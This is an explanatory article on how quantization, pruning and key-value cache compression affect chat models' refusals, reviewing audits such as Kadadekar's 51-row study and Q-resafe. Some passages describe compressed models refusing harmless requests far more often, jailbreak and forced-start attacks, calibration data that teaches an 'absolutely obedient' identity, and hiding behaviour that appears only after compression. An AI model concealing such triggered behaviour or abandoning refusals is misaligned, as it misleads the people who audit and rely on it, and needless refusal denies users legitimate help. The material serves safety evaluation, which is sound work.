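# How Model Compression Can Preserve or Sabotage Alignment

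## How compression works and where calibration data enters

Model compression shrinks a trained neural network so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A large language model consists mostly of billions of weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 GB at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could hold in 2022 (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, *GPTQ*, 2022). Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Distillation, another form of compression, trains a new and usually smaller model to imitate the old one, and is not covered here.

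Developers usually train a chat model to behave safely before release, and compression alters the same weights that hold the result of that training. Compression can therefore weaken safety training by accident, but a method can also aim to protect it. Someone who knows in advance how compression will change the weights can also hide behaviour that appears only after the model is compressed. All three possibilities depend on fairly simple arithmetic, namely which weights change, by how much, and whether any sample text, called calibration data, influences the choice.

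### What the experiments measure

"Alignment" is a broad term, but in compression experiments it mostly means that a chat model declines harmful requests. Some experiments test for truthfulness instead, often with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and others test for social bias.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to misread on its own, because a model that declines every request scores 100%. Careful experimenters therefore also report how often the model declines harmless requests.

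Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test prompts on which a model shows the unwanted behaviour being studied. In a typical example, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 300 harmful requests, has a second language model grade each answer for harmfulness on a 5-point scale, and counts a 4 or a 5 as a success. In this setting ASR is roughly the opposite of the refusal rate, but not exactly, because a badly damaged model may answer a dangerous question with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor useful help. The same paper also uses ASR to measure how often a model refuses innocent questions and how often it slips a chosen word into its answers, so a high ASR can mean that a model refuses too little or far too much.

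Perplexity measures something else, how well a model predicts ordinary text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, define perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

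perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to guessing among eight equally likely tokens. The reputations of most compression methods are based on perplexity, usually computed on Wikipedia articles or web pages.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to safety. The text contains no requests to a chatbot for help with a crime, so a model could lose its refusals entirely with hardly any change in perplexity. Frantar and colleagues partly conceded this in their ethics statement, which asks for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide the fact that quantization does more damage on some inputs than on others. Chang and colleagues measured this damage on 10,000 web documents, for four models and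 several methods. They found that different methods do badly on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors across 50 pairs of methods. The documents were ordinary web pages, so the result doesn't show whether harmful requests are among the inputs most affected.

Averages over benchmark tests have the same weakness. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantized instruction-tuned models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Anyone who checked only the average of six standard tests would have seen one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B gain 0.3 points and missed its fall from 76.2 to 47.5 on a test of following instructions. The same method lowered the 70-billion-weight model's score on that test by only 0.3 points, so the large drop may be due to something specific to the 405B build.

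### Rounding one block of weights

A quantized model stores a small integer for each weight and one scale for each block of weights. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05. A symmetric 4-bit grid has integer levels from −7 to 7. *LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) computes the scale, which is the distance between levels, by dividing the largest absolute weight by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the scale for this block is 0.82/7 ≈ 0.117. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, and multiplies by the scale again when the model runs.

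| Original weight | Divided by the step | Stored integer | Weight after quantization | Range that rounds to the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.82 | (sets the step) |
| −0.31 | −2.65 | −3 | −0.35 | −0.410 to −0.293 |
| 0.12 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.059 to 0.176 |
| −0.05 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 | −0.059 to 0.059 |

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a different convention, dividing by 8, which makes the step 0.1025 and shifts the ranges slightly, but the logic is the same.

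As the last column shows, any value from about 0.059 to 0.176 is rounded to 0.117. This range is called the rounding interval, and it contains close to 200 different numbers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Since every weight has such an interval, an enormous number of full-precision models share the same quantized model, and they can behave differently from one another. Further training that lowers 0.12 to 0.07 changes the original model but not the 4-bit copy, as long as the 0.82 weight stays the same. A much smaller change, from 0.175 to 0.177, crosses a boundary and shifts the quantized weight by a whole step.

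A quantized model can lack a change that someone made to the original, so testing the original provides only limited evidence about the quantized copy.

### Plain rounding: LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4

The simplest quantizers do what the table shows and need only the weights. They are a form of post-training quantization (PTQ), which means quantizing a finished model with little or no further training. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap* that for plain rounding, anyone can compute the exact rounding intervals as long as the weights that set the scale stay fixed.

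Plain rounding handles outliers poorly. If the 0.82 in the block above were 8.2, the step would grow to 1.17 and the other three weights would all round to zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this problem in the activations, the numbers that flow through a model as it processes text. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few activation dimensions have values up to 20 times larger than the rest. LLM.int8() stores weights and activations in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row and column, but handles the outlier dimensions in 16 bits. It identifies these dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, while the model runs, so it needs no calibration text. On a model with 13 billion weights, 8-bit rounding with a single scale per matrix raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() kept it at 12.45.

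*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat. NF4 divides the weights into blocks of 64, each with its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, and NF4 places its 16 levels at quantiles of that curve rather than at even intervals, so each level represents about the same number of weights. The rounding intervals are therefore narrow near zero and wide towards the ends. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which *QLoRA* reduces to about 0.13 bits by quantizing the scales as well.

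FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. Its levels are also unevenly spaced, but they aren't fitted to the bell curve. In the QLoRA tests, NF4 did better than both FP4 and 4-bit integers.

### GPTQ: making up for each rounding error

Each row of a layer's weights multiplies a list of inputs and adds up the products, so an error in one weight can offset an error in another. GPTQ uses this to quantize the weights in a way that can preserve the layer's output better than rounding each weight to its nearest level. For each layer, with weights W and with inputs X recorded while calibration text runs through the model, it looks for quantized weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds the weights in sequence, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error.

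Suppose that, in the block from before, the calibration text always makes the input to −0.31 twice the input to 0.12, while the remaining inputs vary independently. Rounding −0.31 to −0.351 introduces an error of 0.041, which counts double because of the larger input. GPTQ compensates by raising 0.12 by 0.083, to 0.203. That rounds to 0.234, which is two steps above zero instead of the one step that plain rounding would give. The pair's combined error falls from 0.086 times the smaller input to 0.031 times.

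The weight 0.12 is well inside the interval for 0.117, but GPTQ changes it to 0.234 because a weight's final value depends on its neighbours and on the calibration text. The intervals in the table therefore no longer hold for each weight separately. If the inputs had been unrelated in the calibration text, GPTQ would have made no correction and 0.12 would have become 0.117.

GPTQ preserves quality much better than plain rounding. Frantar and colleagues used it to quantize OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, in about four hours on one graphics processor. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised the model's perplexity from 8.34 in full precision to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity in the thousands, while GPTQ reached 8.68. The calibration data were 128 random excerpts of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of crawled web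 pages.

### AWQ: finer rounding where inputs are large

AWQ, or activation-aware weight quantization, is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest and can't be identified by their size alone. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits by plain rounding, which raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels (all the weights that one input feeds) in 16 bits. Keeping the channels with the largest weights reduced perplexity only to 22.37, while keeping those with the largest inputs reduced it to 11.39.

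Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets most of the benefit by scaling instead. It multiplies an important weight by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching input by s, which leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding error. In the example block, −0.05 rounds to zero. If the weight is doubled first, it becomes −0.10 and rounds to −0.117. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of −0.059, so the error drops from 0.05 to 0.009.

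Scaling a weight up by s multiplies its error by (Δ′/Δ)·(1/s), where Δ and Δ′ are the quantization steps before and after scaling. A scaled-up weight seldom becomes the largest in its block, so Δ′ usually equals Δ and the error falls to about 1/s of its original size. If s is too large, however, the scaled weights increase the step size, which makes the other weights in the block less accurate. For OPT-6.7B, s = 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and s = 4 a slightly worse 12.36. AWQ therefore searches for the best scaling in each layer, using the average size of each input on a small calibration set.

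AWQ takes only averages from the calibration text, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of text. Lin and colleagues calibrated OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or Enron emails, then tested it on both. When the calibration and test text did not match, perplexity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. This is good evidence that the choice of calibration text affects the compressed model, and affects it more when a method fits its weights to the text in more detail. The tests measured only perplexity at 3 bits, so they don't show whether the choice of text also affects refusals.

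### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains the model further while rounding its weights. The software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, rounds them for each pass through the model, measures the error in the output, and updates the full-precision copy. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradients that training relies on, so QAT usually treats the rounding step as if it passed gradients through unchanged. Over many updates, the weights settle at values where rounding does little harm.

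QAT is expensive, which is why most work on language models uses PTQ instead, and it raises the question of what to train on. Liu and colleagues warn that text from too narrow a domain will probably hurt the model. They add that a model's original training, which increasingly includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, would be very hard to repeat. Their way round this is to let the model write its own training text, about 100,000 samples, and to train the quantized copy to match the full-precision model's predictions on it. (The loss function comes from distillation, but the "student" is the same model with rounded weights.)

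With weights at 4 bits and everything else at 16, LLaMA-7B averaged 64.4% on a set of common-sense tests after quantization-aware training (QAT), compared with 63.0% after plain rounding and 66.2% uncompressed. Quantizing more of the computation increased QAT's advantage. With activations at 8 bits and the model's stored record of earlier tokens at 4, QAT scored 60.7% and the best post-training method scored 43.2%. The LLaMA models in these tests had no safety training, so the results don't show whether training a model to match a teacher on self-generated text would also preserve refusals.

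### Three ways to choose which weights to delete

Pruning needs a rule for choosing which weights to remove. A common target is half the weights in every layer. Sometimes the removal follows a 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, because some graphics processors can take advantage of that pattern.

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value |W| and deletes the smallest. It needs no data, but it works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that OPT-175B kept its accuracy under magnitude pruning only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

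A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) therefore introduces Wanda, a method that scores each weight as |W| · ‖X‖₂, where ‖X‖₂ is the norm of the weight's input over the calibration text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Wanda compares scores only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

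If a row has just two weights, 0.5 and −0.3, and Wanda must delete one, the choice depends on the calibration text. If both inputs have norm 1 on that text, the scores are 0.5 and 0.3, and Wanda deletes −0.3. If different text gives norms of 1 and 4, the scores are 0.5 and 1.2, and Wanda deletes 0.5, even though the model and the pruning rule are the same.

SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes to compensate for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ compensates for rounding. From the calibration inputs it builds a matrix H = XXᵀ, which records the size of each input and how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. The score of weight m is w²ₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ, the squared error that deleting the weight would cause if the other weights in the row then moved to their best new values. In practice, SparseGPT adjusts only the weights it has not yet processed. It selects weights to delete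 in blocks of 128 columns. Sun and colleagues show that if the inputs are uncorrelated, the score reduces to the square of Wanda's.

Suppose the inputs to the two-weight row, with norms of 1 and 4, also have a cosine similarity of 0.5 on the calibration text. SparseGPT gives the 0.5 weight a score of 0.19 and the −0.3 weight a score of 1.08, so it deletes the 0.5 weight, as Wanda does. But it also changes the remaining weight from −0.3 to about −0.24, which partly compensates for the deleted weight's contribution to the row's output.

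In Sun and colleagues' tests, SparseGPT's extra repair step helped little. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.9% with SparseGPT, 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-65B lost little accuracy under the two methods that use calibration data, falling from 67.0% to 66.3% with SparseGPT and 66.7% with Wanda, while magnitude pruning reduced it to 62.7%.

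### Four uses of calibration data

For questions about safety, grouping compression methods by how they use sample text is more useful than dividing them into quantization and pruning. The same group can include methods of both kinds.

| Use of calibration data | Methods | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| None | LLM.int8(), NF4, FP4, magnitude pruning | Nothing |
| Scoring weights | Wanda, AWQ | Which weights disappear, or which get finer rounding |
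| Adjusting the remaining weights | GPTQ, SparseGPT | The values of weights that the method has yet to round or that survive pruning |
| Fine-tuning on the data | QAT | Potentially every weight |

AWQ does not delete weights, but it belongs with Wanda because both use the calibration text only to measure how large each input is. The k-quants in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, belong with the methods that use no data, even though they search for good scales rather than simply rounding.

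The further down the table a method is, the more the calibration text can change the model's behaviour, for better or worse. People rarely give that text much thought. GPTQ's 128 excerpts came from crawled web pages, and Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda and SparseGPT on 128 sequences from the same collection. Egashira and colleagues report in their pruning paper that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, offers those web pages and Wikipedia text among its default choices. Such text seldom shows an assistant refusing a dangerous request, so any method that uses it to score weights can give low scores to weights that matter mainly for refusals.

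## Quantized models that keep their quality but refuse less

People who quantize a model often check first whether it still answers well, and test its safety later or not at all. This makes sense only if quantization that harms safety also harms quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this on six open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Several quantized copies did as well as the originals on ordinary tasks but refused far fewer harmful requests. Other researchers have quantized similar models to 4 bits and found almost no change in refusals. Differences in software, prompts and grading probably explain much, but not all, of the disagreement.

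### The 51-row audit

Each of the 51 rows in Kadadekar's data is one model in one format. The models are Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty rows use GGUF, with up to seven levels per model, from 16-bit down to Q2_K. The digit in a GGUF name gives the approximate number of bits per weight, although Q4_K_M uses about 4.85. The other eleven rows are 4-bit copies, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

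The model in each row answered 735 ordinary prompts, covering summarization, questions and code, and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar scored the quality of the ordinary answers in three ways. The most important is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The safety prompts were made up of 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), 198 questions about social stereotypes and 50 questions from TruthfulQA. Kadadekar counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and separately used a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge each reply. Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 replies, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them.

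Kadadekar calls a row a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Such a model would pass a quality check. If quality falls by 2 to 5 points, the row is a "near-hidden danger". Nine rows were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate, by keywords (points) |
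|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ rows are hidden dangers. The other four, all Qwen models, also refused less than their baselines. In the 1.5B model, quality fell by about 13 points too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

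GGUF did much better at moderate sizes. At both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, the refusal rate according to the judge changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models. Kadadekar still doesn't give Q4_K_M general approval, because one of its six rows failed the full safety review. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account from Kadadekar's research programme, that row was Phi-2, which failed because its truthfulness score changed by 11 points. The test had only 50 truthfulness questions and could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 28 points, so the 11-point change is a weak reason to reject the format.

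Kadadekar also compared quality measures with safety measures across formats, in 36 pairings. In every pairing, the two moved together in some of the six models and in opposite directions in others. Chance alone would produce nearly the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would agree on a direction only about 3% of the time, so around 35 of the 36 pairings would split. But a quality score unrelated to safety is no more useful as a safety check than one that misleads.

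### How much of the 68-point drop comes from quantization

The largest drop in refusals, by keyword count, was for Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, from 93.6% to 25.5%. The drop was smaller when measured by the judge. *Technical Report 134* gives a fall from 100% to 55.7%, while the paper puts the largest judged change for any GPTQ model at 51 percentage points. The two measures differ partly because quantized models often refuse in words that aren't on the keyword list. For Phi-2 under GPTQ, keyword matching counted 3.2% of replies as refusals, while the judge counted 41.9%.

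The keyword count also affects which rows qualify as hidden dangers. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists judged drops of only 3.6 points for the two GGUF rows in that group, below the 10-point threshold. But the judge confirmed drops of more than 20 points for both Llama models under AWQ and GPTQ, and for Phi-2 under GPTQ. Claude's agreement with Gemma supports the judge's labels but not the keyword counts.

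A bigger problem is that Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, a Hugging Face software library, but compared them with GGUF baselines running in Ollama. *Technical Report 142* acknowledges that this may contribute to the gaps. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) gives an idea of how much. Kadadekar ran Llama-3.2-1B at full precision in two other programs, vLLM and TGI, where it refused about 54% of plainly harmful requests and 50% of jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies in Ollama refused 88–95% of the harmful requests and 92–98% of the jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar suspects the chat template, the hidden text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, but has not isolated the cause.

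If Transformers behaves like vLLM, the full-precision model would refuse about 52% of the harmful prompts, and GPTQ would account for a drop of about 26 points instead of 68. This is a rough estimate because *Technical Report 136* did not test Transformers. The difference between programs was also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 3 to 7 points on a combined safety score.

The rise in quality is suspicious too. *Technical Report 134* attributes it to the model writing fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but the quality scores come from a separate set of ordinary prompts, so those answers can't have raised them. It's not obvious how rounding a model to 4 bits could raise its quality score by 8 points, whereas a different chat template could change both its answers and its refusals. Running the full-precision model in Transformers on the same prompts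 would show how much of each change comes from the software.

### The search for an internal cause

Kadadekar then looked for an internal measurement that would identify the dangerous AWQ and GPTQ models. One candidate was the refusal direction, a single direction in the activations that largely controls refusal in many chat models. Harmful requests push the activations along this direction, and the model then declines. Rotating it might stop a model from refusing when it should, so Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantization. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model, including those that lost most of their refusals.

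In a second test, Kadadekar examined the 5% of neurons in each layer that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons received 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. The gap is very unlikely to be chance, but it appeared in safe and dangerous models alike and did not predict which ones would fail. The model's uncertainty about its first token and changes in its confidence were no better at predicting failure.

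Even if the refusal direction stays stable, how strongly each prompt activates it could still change. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) also measured this activation strength. In a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that had become easier to lead into harmful answers, the activations had moved away from refusal. But they had moved almost as far in other altered copies whose behaviour had not changed.

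The wording of the refusals was more informative. Chat models tend to refuse with the same few phrases, and in the dangerous rows these became less consistent. Kadadekar combined four features into a Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI): the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share with an opening that occurs only once, the overall variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal. The score is

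RTSI = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all rows, and wᵢ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the most common opening lost 34 points of its share and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which gave a score of 0.43.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten hidden or near-hidden dangers and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized rows. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff on the same data, so the index may do worse on other models. It also flagged every AWQ and GPTQ row, so it may partly be detecting the change of software. The index saves less work than it seems to, because computing it requires running the model on harmful requests, and a judge could grade those replies directly.

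### Quantizing the key-value cache

Compressing the key-value cache can also make refusals disappear, even when the model's weights are unchanged. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The software stores both in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In long conversations the cache takes up most of the memory, so many operators store it at lower precision. This is a setting in the software that runs the model, so a safety test with an uncompressed cache does not cover it.

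*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Its main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance once the cache is quantized. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern with a 3-bit cache, losing only 1.7% of its refusals while its perplexity was 31.

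The bit width at which models broke down varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits, but the failure was easy to detect because its perplexity rose 1,803-fold. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Yi-9B lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at 2 bits. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

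Most of these tests simulated the compression, but Xu and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, also tried real settings in vLLM. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point format called e5m2, which uses five bits for the range of a number and only two for its fraction. The loss was 7.1% with a format that has three fraction bits, and only 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced levels. Xu and colleagues put the gap between the largest and smallest of these losses at about 150-fold, so the number of bits alone is clearly a poor guide to how many refusals a model will lose.

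Their explanation starts from the same problem with outliers that affects weights, here among the channels (the individual dimensions of a key or value). If refusals depend on small channels that share a scale with much larger ones, they suffer. To test for this, Xu and colleagues quantize the most sensitive layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and compute

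PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the fraction by which the flip rate, the share of refusals lost, falls when each channel gets its own scale. If a shared scale loses 40% of refusals and separate scales lose 8%, PCR is 0.8, which suggests that outliers made the shared scale too coarse for the channels that refusal depends on. A low PCR suggests that refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so finer scales won't help much. Models also differ in how many layers are sensitive. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantizing the cache of the first layer alone to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals, whereas in Yi-9B the sensitivity was spread over 33 of 48 layers. Xu and colleagues used these measurements to choose repairs that restored up to 97% of the lost refusals.

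### Studies that find little harm

The older, reassuring view appears in *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024), a survey of ways to run models efficiently. It concluded that moderate compression such as 8-bit quantization does not significantly reduce safety, although it might make some jailbreaks easier. In the same year, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong, Duan and colleagues, extended the tests of compressed models from accuracy to trustworthiness. Kaya lists it among audits whose results differ in direction from one model or method to another.

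Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared newer quantization methods at 4 and 2 bits on four benchmarks in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025). They had people check some of the automatic grading. The effects depended on the model. By Kaya's count, the study covers 66 quantized variants, and no method was consistently the safest.

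The largest recent study to find that quantization mostly preserves safety is Prasad and Pal (2026), *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Prasad and Pal ran nine chat models at 16 bits, 8 bits (with GPTQ) and 4 bits (with AWQ), each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attack success at 4 bits was the same as at full precision or lower. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

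Temperature mattered more. At a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53%, even though average attack success changed only modestly. This instability is a weakness because a user who is refused once can ask again. Harmful replies can also appear at lower temperatures. *Q-resafe* (2025), mainly a study of calibration data and safety repair, shows a prompt on which Llama-2-7B-chat gave an unsafe answer after the temperature was lowered from 0.9 to 0.7. Prasad and Pal also found that quantization and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

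*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports similarly mild results for individual models. On English jailbreak prompts, Gemma-7B gave safe answers 92.9% of the time at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, which is within the variation between runs. But another method, SmoothQuant, made Gemma produce invalid output on 99.8% of prompts. None of those replies counted as unsafe, so measuring only attack success would have made the broken model look safe.

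*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) claims that compression "systematically degrades guardrails" and illustrates this with a request that a model refuses at 16 bits but answers in full at 4 bits. One example is weak evidence, because even harmless changes to a model flip some of its answers.

### Why the studies disagree

Kaya found that 8-bit quantization left the overall rate of harmful replies statistically unchanged in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, but changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts. Some replies became harmful and a similar number became safe. Xu and colleagues count only lost refusals, so they miss the replies that became safe. This probably has little effect on their results, since simulated 8-bit rounding of the cache flipped only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals, but it would matter more with borderline prompts.

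Kaya found two real changes at 4 bits, in opposite directions. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before quantization. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in that test, but when it began its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, it complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at spotting harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

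Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have affected these models the same way by building full-precision copies with artificial errors as large as the real rounding errors. On average, neither random noise nor the real errors in shuffled order changed either model's behaviour much. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, the estimated effects reversed too, though neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. Halving Llama's errors left its predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points. The direction of a change in behaviour therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, and two careful audits of different 4-bit copies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions.

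This also explains why bits per weight predict so little. Three of the 4-bit formats Kaya tested made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant after a forced start. A fourth, MXFP4, damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text the most but did not make it more compliant. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M, made without calibration data, changed neither model significantly. Kadadekar's results for Q4_K_M are consistent with this, so the evidence for that format is fairly reassuring, at least for small models.

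The two studies conflict on AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar reports that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under both methods, and the judge's assessments also showed a drop. In Kaya's tests on jailbreak prompts, the same model became 5.2 points less compliant under GPTQ and did not change significantly under AWQ. Differences in the prompts or the quantization software could explain the conflict. Kaya's comparison is more trustworthy because it ran the original model and its AWQ and GPTQ copies in the same program, while Kadadekar's did not.

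Model size explains some of the pattern. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit, and Mistral-7B lost far fewer. With a quantized cache, Mistral-Small-24B remained safe at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B did not. But Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits, and Phi-2, with 2.8 billion weights, lost more under GPTQ than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A high initial refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing after quantization. In Prasad and Pal's study, the model that was weakest at the start was the one that clearly deteriorated, but in Kadadekar's audit, Llama-3.2-1B started with the highest keyword refusal rate and lost the most refusals.

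The same quantized model can look damaged or unharmed depending on the prompt. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was more harmful than the original only when the software began the model's reply for it, and the difference was clear only when that opening was strongly compliant. The effect was absent with the jailbreak prompts and a generic opening, "Sure, here is", so an audit that used only ordinary jailbreak prompts would have missed it.

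Graders disagree about the size of an effect and sometimes measure different things. Kaya's hand labels put Qwen's increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error, compared with 6.2 for the automatic judge. Most of the disputed replies had begun to comply when they reached the length limit, and the judge often counted them as harmless. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, also from Kadadekar's programme, compares general language models with models trained to detect unsafe content. The two kinds of judge agreed less often than they would by chance, because the general models assessed whether a reply was a refusal, while the specialists assessed how harmful the request and reply were together. A specialist can therefore mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the question was dangerous.

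## What changes when the calibration data are harmful or benign

The earlier audits compared formats, bit widths and software, but did not deliberately vary the calibration text. *Q-resafe* did. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization, and with 71% to 85% after three kinds of quantization that used ten harmful examples. However, most of that increase comes from training the model on harmful examples, which ruins refusals with or without quantization. Many common methods use the calibration text only to set scales, score weights or correct rounding errors. There is much less evidence about how these methods affect refusals, and the effects found so far are smaller.

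### Three datasets of ten examples

The benign dataset in *Q-resafe* has ten conversations drawn at random from UltraChat, a collection of harmless chats. The identity-shifting dataset has ten handwritten examples that teach the model to play an absolutely obedient agent but contain no openly toxic content. The openly harmful dataset pairs ten requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, with harmful answers.

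The experiment used these datasets with three methods. AQLM represents groups of weights as sums of entries from learned codebooks, and here it includes some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding. QLoRA quantizes the model first and then trains a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. The study tested its fourth method, AWQ, differently.

The table shows attack success rates at 4 bits. The "fine-tuning only" rows, taken from the paper's appendix, show the rates for unquantized models after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

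| Model | Method | Benign | Identity-shifting | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
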